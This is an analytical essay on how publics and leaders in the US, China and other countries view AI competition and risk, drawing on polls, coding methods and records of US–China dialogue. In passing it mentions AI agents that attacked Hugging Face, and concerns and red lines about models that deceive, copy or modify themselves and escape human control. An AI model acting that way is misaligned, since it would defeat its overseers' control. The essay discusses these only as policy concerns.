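Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a report that came out in June 2026. In *People around the world see a winner on AI*, Dahlkamp (2026) reports for Politico that people in 11 of the countries, including Canada, France and the United Kingdom, saw China as the leader in AI. Majorities in Japan, India and Vietnam named the United States, but only 23 percent of Germans did.

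China's lead was narrower than some of the coverage implies. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports "a clear majority" for China in each of the 11 countries, but South China Morning Post's *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (2026) gives the share choosing China in Canada, Britain and France as "at least 40 per cent". If many people were unsure, China could come first in a country while getting well under half of the answers.

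The shares also depend heavily on the question. According to Futurism, 51 percent of Americans named the United States and 24 percent named China, whereas Pew's June survey found 12 percent for the United States and 36 percent for China. Pew let people answer that the two were about equal. Removing that option should raise China's share, yet it was a third lower in the other poll, so the wording or the samples must account for the rest of the difference. Comparing countries within one poll is safer than relying on any single percentage.

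Newsmax's *Poll Finds Allies Cooling on US, Eyeing China* (2026) reports that an earlier Public First poll for Politico interviewed 10,289 adults in five countries from 6 to 9 February. In that poll, 55 percent of Germans put China ahead in technology and 30 percent the United States, according to a Polish news report, Interia's *Miażdżący sondaż dla Trumpa. Najwięksi sojusznicy zwracają się ku Chinom*. China also led by 17 points in Canada, 18 in Britain and 14 in France. But the question was about technology in general, so respondents could have been thinking of Chinese electric cars, for example, rather than AI.

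None of this measures the rivalry view. A person can think that China is ahead and not care.

### Whether it matters who wins

In early 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the United States, China, the European Union (EU) and their own country to regulate the use of AI effectively. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) gives the results by country. The gap between a public's trust in the United States and its trust in China is a rough sign of whether it would prefer one of them to be in charge.

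| Country | Trust US (%) | Trust China (%) | Gap (points) | Trust EU (%) | Trust own country (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 58 | 21 | +37 | 53 | 55 |
| India | 64 | 27 | +37 | 44 | 89 |
| Japan | 41 | 7 | +34 | 43 | 41 |
| Canada | 33 | 17 | +16 | 57 | 64 |
| United Kingdom | 37 | 24 | +13 | 56 | 57 |
| Germany | 33 | 23 | +10 | 71 | 70 |
| France | 21 | 17 | +4 | 47 | 47 |
| Brazil | 35 | 32 | +3 | 26 | 36 |
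| Nigeria | 79 | 79 | 0 | 72 | 46 |
| Indonesia | 54 | 64 | −10 | 58 | 74 |
| Mexico | 24 | 38 | −14 | 35 | 50 |

People in Japan, South Korea and India, all near China, seem to have a strong preference about who leads. In eight of the 24 countries other than the United States, the gap was 4 points or less in either direction, which is about what chance could produce. People there may not mind who leads, or equal numbers may have strong and opposite preferences.

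Trust in a country to regulate AI partly reflects whether people like that country. In Turkey, Poushter and colleagues found that 57 percent of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 percent of those with an unfavourable view. Michigan Public (2026) reports that between February and May 2026, Pew found that more people had a favourable view of China than of the United States in 25 of 36 countries and territories, while the United States led in only six. Trust in the United States to regulate AI has therefore probably fallen since Poushter and colleagues measured it.

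Pew repeated the trust question in 2026, but in 12 other places. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) reports a median, or middle value when the countries are in order, of 43 percent for China, 35 for the United States and 34 for the EU. The 2025 medians were 27, 37 and 53. The two years are hard to compare because most of the 12 are middle-income countries, where people tend to view China more kindly. Among the nine middle-income countries in the 2025 survey, the medians were already 39 percent for China, 50 for the United States and 42 for the EU. Compared with those figures, the 2026 median is 4 points higher for China, 8 lower for the EU and 15 lower for the United States, whose overall median fell only 2 points. Even this comparison is shaky, because the new group includes Pakistan, a close partner of China.

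Many people may be concerned with staying independent of both the United States and China. The Next Web reports that more than three-quarters of Public First's respondents thought it important to keep their data in their own country. They trusted AI models from their own country most, followed by Japanese models and then, just behind, American ones. Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust. Few respondents are likely to have used a Japanese model, so they were probably rating the country rather than the software. Most of those who distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

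In six EU countries polled in March 2026, an average of 36 percent considered the United States a threat to Europe and 29 percent considered China one, according to bne IntelliNews' *Europeans fear Washington more than Beijing for the first time, Politico reports* (2026). Europeans who fear both have a stake in the AI race between the two countries but don't side with either. Some Europeans may instead see Russia as the rival, since *Beyond Killer Robots* found that support for military AI was correlated with distrust of Russia in four European countries.

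### Fear of AI itself

Just over a third of Public First's respondents ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose geopolitical rivalries, immigration or energy security. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* adds that loss of human control, job losses and misuse were among the most common fears about AI. These results are only weak evidence that the shared-threat view is more widespread than the rivalry view, because many of the people worried about AI must have been thinking of their jobs, and someone afraid of a clash between Washington and Beijing could have picked war from the list instead.

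Two large surveys published within a week of each other in September 2026 covered different attitudes toward AI. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) found that in 34 of 37 countries, people were more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup also surveyed 37 countries, and that in 34 of them more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. Both findings can be right, since a person may enjoy using a chatbot and also expect AI to eliminate jobs. Neither question was about extinction or rival states.

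Concern about AI is more common in richer countries. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) found that a median of 40 percent of people in 18 high-income countries were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 31 percent in 18 middle-income countries.

People in English-speaking countries are even more pessimistic about AI. In a nine-country survey by the pollster Mandate, 50 percent of Americans and 46 percent of Britons thought AI was already harming society, compared with 35 percent in continental Europe, according to Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*. Between 41 and 45 percent of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or didn't know whether AI was good or bad. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) reports that 29 percent of Britons were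 excited by AI products, far below the 32-country average of 51 percent. So American opinion about AI is a fair guide to British opinion but a poor guide to opinion in Italy or India.

### Who pays for polls on limits

Britain has some of the few polls outside the United States about limiting the most powerful AI. In two of them, more than seven in ten Britons backed a global watchdog and a halt to the quick development of superintelligence. Both polls came from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for such limits.

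The Tony Blair Institute is a think tank that wants Britain to adopt AI faster. Its report *What the UK Thinks About AI* nevertheless says that in a poll it ran with Ipsos, 39 percent of British adults saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20 percent as an opportunity. This evidence of British wariness is more believable because it goes against the institute's interests, but it doesn't show that Britons want to halt AI.

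A halt may also seem to have few downsides to British respondents. Americans have to consider losing a lead to China, but few Britons think of their country as a contender, even though Google DeepMind, a leading laboratory, has its headquarters in London. A tougher survey question would mention the laboratory's jobs and taxes and offer safety rules as an alternative. When offered guardrails, most Americans preferred them to a ban, and Social Europe describes the same demand for rules over bans in Mandate's nine countries.

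*Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), from the advocacy group Safe AI Campaign, found that almost two-thirds of Australians thought AI was moving too fast. In its summary, the group writes that "most" Australians think the risks outweigh the benefits, but the figure it gives is 46 percent. The top concerns were jobs, privacy and criminal misuse, none of which is the danger that ControlAI campaigns about.

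### Comparing answers across languages and cultures

The same question can measure different things in two countries, partly because some publics know much more about AI than others. Fifty-three percent of Singaporeans but 4 percent of Bangladeshis have heard or read a lot about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026). Gallup, which is measuring attitudes to AI in more than 140 countries, has had to write questions for both kinds of public. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, warn that wording that is clear in one country may confuse people in another.

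A median of 55 percent of people in high-income countries and 36 percent in middle-income ones told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs, but 22 and 34 percent, respectively, weren't sure. Leaving out those who were unsure raises the shares to roughly 71 and 55 percent, which narrows the gap only slightly, from 19 points to 16.

Translation can obscure whether people see AI as a shared threat or a rivalry. English distinguishes safety, which suggests accidents, from security, which suggests enemies. German uses *Sicherheit* for both, and Chinese uses *anquan*. A German who wants more *Sicherheit* in AI may be thinking of a system that escapes human control or of Russian hackers. Pollsters often check a translation by having a second translator put it back into English, but this wouldn't catch the ambiguity, because "safety" is a correct translation of *Sicherheit*.

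People also differ in how they use answer scales. In some places, more respondents agree with whatever the interviewer reads out, choose the ends of a scale, or stay in the middle. Suppose that a share $a$ of the public says yes to anything, and that a share $t$ of everyone else really agrees. The poll will then show

$$o = a + (1 - a)t$$

If $t$ is 40 percent in two countries, but $a$ is 10 percent in one and 30 percent in the other, the poll will show 46 and 58 percent, a 12-point difference unrelated to AI.

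Comparing two answers within a country avoids most of this. If the same people say yes to both questions, the measured gap between trust in the United States and trust in China is $(1 - a)(t_{US} - t_{CN})$, which is smaller than the true gap among everyone else but has the same sign. The gaps in the table are therefore more reliable than the shares they come from.

Yes-saying can explain only part of Nigeria's 79 percent trust in both powers. Just 46 percent of Nigerians trusted their own country, so at most 46 percent can have said yes to everything. Even if all of them did, about 61 percent of the others trusted China.

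How pollsters reach people can also affect poll results. Pew telephoned people in most of Europe but interviewed them in person in Nigeria, Kenya, India and Brazil. People may feel rude expressing distrust to an interviewer's face. Online polls avoid this problem but miss people who are offline, and there are probably many more of them in Nigeria than in Germany.

### What these publics can affect

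An agreement between Washington and Beijing would need supplies that some allied governments control. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese and South Korean firms supply other products essential to the industry. A treaty that punished cheating by cutting off chips would fail if these countries kept selling. In 2025, 68 percent of Dutch people trusted the EU to regulate AI and 35 percent trusted the United States, so a Dutch government might find a cutoff easier to defend if the EU required it. Japanese and South Korean voters would probably accept penalties against China more readily than penalties against the United States.

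Middle powers, countries with some influence but far less than the United States or China, could also supply inspectors whom both sides accept, or press for limits together. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned in June 2026 of the risks of depending on others for AI, after American restrictions on Anthropic's models, according to headlines in a news roundup, *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026). In the February poll, 48 percent of Canadians thought their country could rely less on the United States and wanted their government to try, Interia reports. Fifty-seven percent thought it better to depend on China than on the United States under Trump. But most Canadians and Germans who were asked attributed the move towards China to American unreliability, not Chinese reliability, Newsmax notes, so these answers hardly show a wish for China to win.

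People seem to support international rules, but only mildly. Participants in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment preferred them only slightly to national rules, and nobody asked whether their country should join limits that the United States and China had both accepted. Because so many continental Europeans are undecided about AI, their governments probably have considerable freedom in negotiating international rules.

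Elections may matter more than changes of opinion about AI. In Australia, Poushter and colleagues found that 53 percent of people on the right trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 15 percent of those on the left. A change of government could therefore alter how willingly Australia follows the United States on AI, even if Australians' opinions of the technology stay the same.

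## What American and Chinese leaders and experts say

A few hundred officials, legislators, executives and advisers would largely decide whether the United States and China limit AI together. They rarely answer polls, so most evidence of their views comes from what they say in public.

### Turning statements into data

Before reading anything, a researcher should decide whose statements to collect and over what period. A workable list could include each country's leader, its ministers, the legislators who handle technology and the heads of its largest AI companies. The researcher would then collect every public text in which they discussed AI in a given year. Without such a list, the sample tends to over-represent people who make colourful statements about AI.

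Coders then check each passage of a text for three things: a danger from AI itself, which would exist whoever built it; a danger from the rival having AI; and a contest to be ahead. Danger from AI itself indicates the shared-threat view. Danger from the rival and contest both indicate the rivalry view, but coders need to record them separately, just as the RAND survey needed separate questions for them. A passage can receive any number of the three codes, including none.

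The coding rules also have to cover awkward cases. A speaker who calls warnings about AI nonsense has mentioned the danger without believing in it. A witness may quote somebody else, as Feith (2026) did when he repeated to a Senate committee the saying that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. His testimony still gets the contest code, because he went on to argue in his own words that computing power would probably decide the competition. A text that appears in several outlets should count once. For example, a Global Times article attacking Dario Amodei's September essay appeared on a second Chinese state site as People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), and three days later the Russian state outlet Sputnik ran it as *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026).

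Two coders can appear to agree well on a rare code when they don't. Suppose each finds a danger from the rival in 5 of 100 passages, but they pick the same passage only twice. They agree on 94 passages, mostly ones where neither saw anything. Chance alone would produce agreement on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2$, or 90.5 percent, so Cohen's kappa is

$$\frac{0.94 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.37$$

which is poor. Researchers should therefore publish a kappa for each code and not only one for the whole exercise.

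### The 2024 baseline

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) is an early comparison of the two countries' experts. Wasil and Durgin searched for the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, then searched again using further terms from the results, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". Among Chinese experts, they favoured officials and senior academics who advise the government. On the American side, they concentrated on policymakers and people who had testified to government bodies, so they included Yoshua Bengio, although he is a professor in Montreal.

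Some leaders and experts in both countries have worried about AI escaping human control. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. U.S. Representative Don Beyer said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too large to ignore.

But Wasil and Durgin chose quotations *because* they acknowledged extreme risk, and they say plainly that their method was subjective. They didn't use coders or estimate how common such views were. If a share $p$ of 500 prominent people is alarmed, the chance that a thorough search finds at least one of them is

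$$1 - (1 - p)^{500}$$

If only 1 percent of people are alarmed, the search should find about five of them, and the chance of finding at least one is over 99 percent. If 40 percent are alarmed, it should find 200. Either number is enough to fill a page with quotations. The study refutes the claim that no prominent person in China worries about losing control of AI, but it can't show whether such people are typical.

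The three codes give a rough picture of the sample. At least four of the seven Chinese quotations on safety describe a danger from AI itself, and two are about users generating content that the Communist Party forbids. At least three of the five American quotations describe a danger from AI itself, and another, from four senators, warns that foreign adversaries and terrorists could misuse AI. None of the twelve describes a contest, which is unsurprising because Wasil and Durgin searched for statements about risk and left US-China competition to later researchers.

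### American statements since then

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, presents AI as a race for global dominance. A student essay, China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), notes that the plan directs agencies to promote American AI abroad and to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The essay also treats the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute as part of a shift from "safety", which implies a shared danger, to "security", which implies an advantage over others. But the new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, contains neither word, so coders would do better not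 to infer a framing from names.

Trump's remarks in September 2026 focused on the contest with China. Speaking in Ireland the day after Amodei published his call for a slowdown, he said "negative forces" were raising dangers that wouldn't happen, though he said the country could have guardrails, according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). The next day he called the push for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

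At the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders "we have to watch" AI, Hürriyet Daily News reports. He didn't say whether AI's "bad elements" were rogue agents, lost jobs, Chinese hackers or something else, so a strict coder couldn't record a danger from AI itself. The word he used for the regulation he opposed was probably "globalist", not "robust". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reproduces a transcript with "globalist" that an Indian news agency posted with footage of the speech.

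Garekar describes Congress as divided and says it has done little about AI, but some members want much stricter limits than the president does. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Congress can make law only for the United States, and the quoted post doesn't mention China, so her proposal, taken literally, was for unilateral restraint, though she may well want a treaty too.

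Ansari was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer at Meta, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI has named two main risks, people losing control of AI and one person or company gaining too much power through it. Amodei (2026) makes the fullest case for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His two reasons are that AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". All three executives describe a danger from AI itself.

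The same companies have talked differently to other audiences. In 2023 Anthropic's Amodei told the Senate Judiciary Committee that powerful AI might threaten humanity as a whole. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic at a Senate foreign relations hearing, mainly argued that advanced chips could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap with the United States. In a February 2026 memo to the House committee on China about "American-Led, Democratic AI", OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese firms of copying American models' abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers (Mahmood, 2026). Seven months later Altman backed a slowdown. A researcher who ignored the audience might mistake a change of audience for a change of mind, so coders should record the audience for each statement.

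Outside experts disagree too. Feith described a competition that America could win through its lead in chips. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, acknowledged that the competition is fierce but urged both governments to discuss the loss of control over AI and ways to moderate its speed.

### Chinese statements since then

Chinese officials have called for international rules more consistently than American ones. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 proposed testing AI systems according to their risk and sharing the technology as open source so that no country would be left behind. It also supported UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI. A second plan, in July 2025, called for a widely recognised safety framework. Neither plan commits China to stop developing AI at any level of capability.

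Chinese officials have also warned about losing control. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements. It is a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence. In 2023 China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, compared unregulated AI to a "runaway wild horse" and wanted people to be able to press a stop button. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in January 2025 against "reckless competition among countries". In July 2026 Xi called for better measures to "forestall loss of control".

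These are senior people, and Xi's remark matters more than any professor's. But MIRI was looking for promising signals and left out less promising ones. The Daily Jagran reports that in the same Shanghai address, Xi said AI should not be a "solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create new historical injustices. MIRI also cites China's 2017 AI development plan as evidence that China is willing to cooperate, though that plan set the goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030.

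Chinese officials often express rivalry by complaining about American dominance. When Amodei called for tighter controls on China, a foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". A senior security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back others' innovation, and the commerce ministry said Washington wanted a monopoly, according to KPBS. Coders who looked only for the word "race" would miss these statements and conclude that Beijing saw little rivalry.

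China has also had a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), since February 2025. (MIRI dates it to June, apparently because the study it cites came out that month.) *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language articles and party documents. Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government but, unlike the American and British institutes, doesn't itself test advanced models. Several of its leading experts seem truly worried about catastrophe. The researchers judge that the government, whose immediate priority is economic growth, probably supports CnAISDA mostly because it wants to take part in global discussions.

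Xiao, of Tsinghua University, the centre of that coalition, criticises race language. In *Beyond the AI Race*, she argues that it rewards speed over safety, hides how much the two countries' AI industries depend on each other, and makes even defensive steps look hostile. She worries that one side might mistake a malfunction in the other's AI for an attack and have little time to check. That danger comes from AI itself and threatens both countries, even without superintelligence. Xiao accepts that competition will continue and wants the two governments to manage risks separately from it, starting with small steps such as joint exercises.

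### Speakers who use both frames

Amodei's views are a good test of any coding scheme because he wants AI companies to slow down and also wants to deny China advanced chips. The key passage of his September essay, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), contains all three codes. In it, Amodei says that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. He says Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI and, even if they kept control, could dominate democracies militarily.

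The table applies the codes to Amodei and five others. These codings come from a single reading with no second coder, so they illustrate how the method works and where it is hard to apply.

| Speaker and date | Danger from AI itself | Danger from the rival | Contest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, September 2026 | Denied | No | Yes | KPBS |
| Bessent, November 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | The Straits Times |
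| Amodei, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Bauschard |
| Xi, July 2026 | Yes | Hinted at | Criticised | MIRI, The Daily Jagran |
| Xiao, undated | Yes | No | Criticised | Xiao |
| Liu, September 2026 | Unclear | Yes, from companies | Yes, between companies | Zhang |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used both the shared-threat and rivalry frames in one speech, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the two countries should guard against shared risks and keep human judgment in command of AI, and he also spoke of the "demands of competition". He didn't describe a Chinese lead as a danger in that speech, but Amodei's essay attributes that view to him, so the "No" applies only to the speech.

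Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, is harder to code. In a September blog post, translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he expects AI to match his own programming within a year and fears a future in which a few companies control most resources. He continues his work because other companies would build the same systems without him, and he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He feels trapped in an arms race between companies, but the rivalry view concerns states, so a coder would need a rule for whether Anthropic counts as a stand-in for the United States.

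If coders had to give each speaker a single label, one might label Amodei "shared threat" and another "rivalry", and kappa would fall even though both had understood him. Journalists face the same choice, and much of the American coverage was about his call to slow down, while the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

His two positions fit together better than they seem to. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. Suppose that the United States is $m$ months ahead and both countries normally move at the same speed. If American companies work at a fraction $s$ of that speed for $T$ months while China carries on, they delay their own progress by $(1-s)T$ months and lose the same amount of their lead. To stay level or ahead they need

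$$(1 - s)T \le m$$

American developers with a six-month lead over China could gain six months for safety research, either by stopping for six months or by working at half speed for a year. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. Unless the American lead is that long, gaining that much time requires China to slow down too, either by agreement or because it can't get the chips. Amodei's plan includes both an agreement and chip controls, though pursuing the controls may make an agreement harder to reach.

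Bauschard objects that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but assumes, when discussing China, that AI will obey the Chinese state. That isn't quite fair, because the quoted passage covers both cases. Bauschard also asks how large a Chinese lead would have to be, and in which abilities. This is a better criticism, because the passage doesn't answer the question.

Amodei has been consistent about China. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes him telling CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". In November, he again asked for both coordination with China on safety and firm export controls, and wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). His views suggest that fear of AI doesn't always make people less hawkish, although one man's essays can't show how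 common this combination is.

### Asking elites directly

An anonymous survey would give respondents less reason to perform for an audience. The April 2026 poll of senior congressional staff isn't much help, because the relevant question was about what would matter to voters. Pollsters could learn what the staff themselves think by asking them the same questions about AI, China and inspections that they ask the public.

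If 100 randomly selected members of Congress answered a survey, the margin of error would be about 9 points, slightly less than for 100 people from the whole country, because Congress has only 535 members. But members who care about AI would be more likely to reply, so the respondents wouldn't be a random selection, and many members would hand the form to an aide. In China, officials would have to trust that nobody could trace their answers.

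### Cheap statements and costly evidence

Critics in both countries doubt that the people calling for limits mean it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slower pace could protect its position. Chinese state media also attribute Amodei's proposals to commercial interest. A similar suspicion applies to Beijing, because a country that thinks it is behind gains from rules that restrain the country ahead.

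A motive doesn't prove insincerity, since a frightened market leader and a cynical one might both ask for a slowdown. That is exactly why the request tells us so little. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

$$\frac{P(\text{sincere} \mid \text{act})}{P(\text{insincere} \mid \text{act})} = \frac{P(\text{act} \mid \text{sincere})}{P(\text{act} \mid \text{insincere})} \times \frac{P(\text{sincere})}{P(\text{insincere})}$$

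As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a government sincerely wants limits on AI. If 90 percent of sincere governments and 80 percent of insincere ones would make speeches about AI safety, a speech should raise her estimate only to 33 percent. If 30 percent of sincere governments and 3 percent of insincere ones would let foreign inspectors into a data centre, doing so should raise her estimate to 81 percent. An act is informative only if an insincere government would be unlikely to do it, usually because it would lose too much by doing so.

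Anthropic has taken some steps that could hurt its own interests. Amodei writes that it has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access like an employee's and could report embarrassing failures. That is better evidence that the company fears AI than an essay is, although the commitment is voluntary and Anthropic could presumably withdraw it. Chhabra told the Senate that Anthropic also stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned from China. That probably costs it revenue, but it is evidence of the rivalry view, and it may also protect the company from copying. A better test of its fear of AI would be whether it held back a finished model while a competitor released one.

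For China, Singer and colleagues proposed watching whether concrete commitments followed at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2025. Premier Li Qiang used the conference to call for a global framework as soon as possible, but that is a statement rather than a commitment. Rules for China's own companies show more commitment than speeches abroad. One of them, a 2024 standard that Wasil and Durgin quote, mentions loss of control and tells companies to treat with caution any model that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. The standard is much more exact about politics, requiring companies to suspend a user who enters forbidden content three times in a row or five times in a day. It would be far easier to believe that Beijing was worried if the section on self-copying models had similarly exact limits and CnAISDA had the power to block a Chinese model that broke them.

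American leaders could provide comparable evidence by backing a law that delays American models, or by offering to admit inspectors if China did the same. Trump's opposition to international regulation would count as such evidence only if he gave up something he wanted for it, and so far it has mostly pleased his allies.

The two governments' decisions on chips don't fit a simple race either. The United States has licensed sales to China of some powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200, which a government that put winning above all else would not sell. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission in April 2026 that, according to the US commerce secretary, China had not bought any of the chips the United States had recently made available. China apparently preferred to build up its own suppliers, even if that meant temporary shortages. Lohn warned Americans against assuming that China shares their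 fixation on having the most advanced AI. It would also be a mistake to count China's decision to go without the chips as restraint, because its aim was self-reliance.

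## What the records of US–China dialogue show

Unlike a government's own speeches, a joint statement needs wording that both governments accept, so records of dialogue show where their positions overlap. They are poor evidence of how strongly either side holds its position, because negotiators who disagree can usually find a phrase vague enough to suit both. For example, one delegation might take "AI must stay under human control" to mean that no machine may launch a missile, while the other might take it to mean that officials must be able to switch off a chatbot that criticises them.

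Who is talking also matters. In official talks, serving officials speak for their governments and can commit them. In unofficial talks, which diplomats call Track II, scholars and former officials speak only for themselves. They can be franker and more exact, but their agreements aren't binding.

### Official talks in 2023 and 2024

In November 2023, about thirty governments, including those of the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI at Bletchley Park in England. They recognised that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm, by accident as well as on purpose. In a line that MIRI quotes, they also agreed that many of AI's risks were "inherently international in nature". This is close to the shared-threat view, but the declaration set no limit on AI development, so governments gave up very little by signing it.

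Fifteen months later, at a summit in Paris, China signed the joint declaration, while the United States and Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, refused. Trump had taken office three weeks earlier. A signature is evidence of the position of the government that signs, and a later government may take a different one.

The Bletchley summit may have had more effect inside China. Singer and colleagues argue that by attending such events, senior Chinese figures made AI safety a legitimate policy subject at home, though one that ranked below economic growth. Well-connected experts then set up CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, and launched it alongside the Paris summit.

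Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two sides issued separate summaries and no joint statement. The United States said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and China said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

The most specific commitment came in Lima that November, when Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States gave up nothing, because it had adopted that policy in 2022. China's agreement was more informative, because it had made no such public commitment before, even after an American official urged it to in May 2024. The agreement does not cover the steps before the decision, so an AI could still interpret radar signals and recommend a strike. It also does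 not provide for verification, which would be extremely hard for software inside a nuclear command system.

Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce in October 2025 without a framework for cooperation on AI. In 2026, the student essay in China Focus warned that there might be no such framework under Trump, but one followed that September.

### Unofficial talks and who joins them

The Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, has convened five International Dialogues on AI Safety since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, American and Chinese participants named five red lines for AI, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons. In Venice that September, they called for international funds for research on safety and verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they discussed AI systems that deceive people. These statements are much more specific than anything the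 two governments have signed, partly because the signatories don't have to carry them out.

An older series of dialogues between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began in 2019. Funded by private foundations, it has run for twelve rounds and continued through a pandemic and two changes of American president. Its main product is a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The glossary helps prevent misunderstandings over words such as "safety" and "security", but it commits neither country to anything.

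Someone who thinks the other country will cheat on any agreement is unlikely to spend a week drafting a statement with its scientists. Let $p$ be the share of a country's AI experts who favour cooperation, $a$ the chance that one of them joins the talks, and $b$ the chance that any other expert does. The share of participants who favour cooperation is then

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1 - p)b}$$

Suppose that half of the experts who favour cooperation would join a dialogue, and one in twenty of the others would. If only 20 percent of all experts favour cooperation, 71 percent of the participants will. If 60 percent of all experts do, 94 percent of the participants will. Either group could produce a warm statement, particularly if the doubters decline to sign, so the statement is very weak evidence of how many experts favour cooperation, and even weaker evidence of the government's view.

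Defenders of these talks reply that some participants advise their governments. CnAISDA's leading figures include Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist who attended the Shanghai dialogue; Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Singer and colleagues saw signs in a speech by Xi that CnAISDA might be influencing China's leaders, but in June 2025 they found that its international work had not yet led to substantive safety policy in China.

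China Focus claims that the researchers at the International Dialogues are the same people who advise their governments. This claim is weaker for the United States, because China Focus also says that the Americans in unofficial talks and those who brief Congress on AI are largely separate groups. For example, nobody has a formal route for getting the glossary's definitions into American technical standards.

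The essay describes the opposite problem in China, where participants may be too close to the state to speak independently. Their signatures are therefore weaker evidence of their private beliefs, but could be better evidence of what Beijing will tolerate, since a professor who depends on official favour has reason not to sign a text the government dislikes.

Other Chinese advisers oppose slowing AI development. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that development came first and fears alone shouldn't justify limits on it, according to sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post's coverage. 72news.ru's *Китайские эксперты отвергли призывы Запада замедлить развитие ИИ* (2026) adds that Gong Ke, head of a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence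 and the market to set the pace. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules haven't prevented innovation. So one adviser's signature on a statement doesn't mean that the government's advisers agree.

Gao would still restrict systems that can change their own goals or go beyond their design, a position close to the Beijing red lines. An adviser who opposes a general slowdown might therefore accept a ban on particular abilities.

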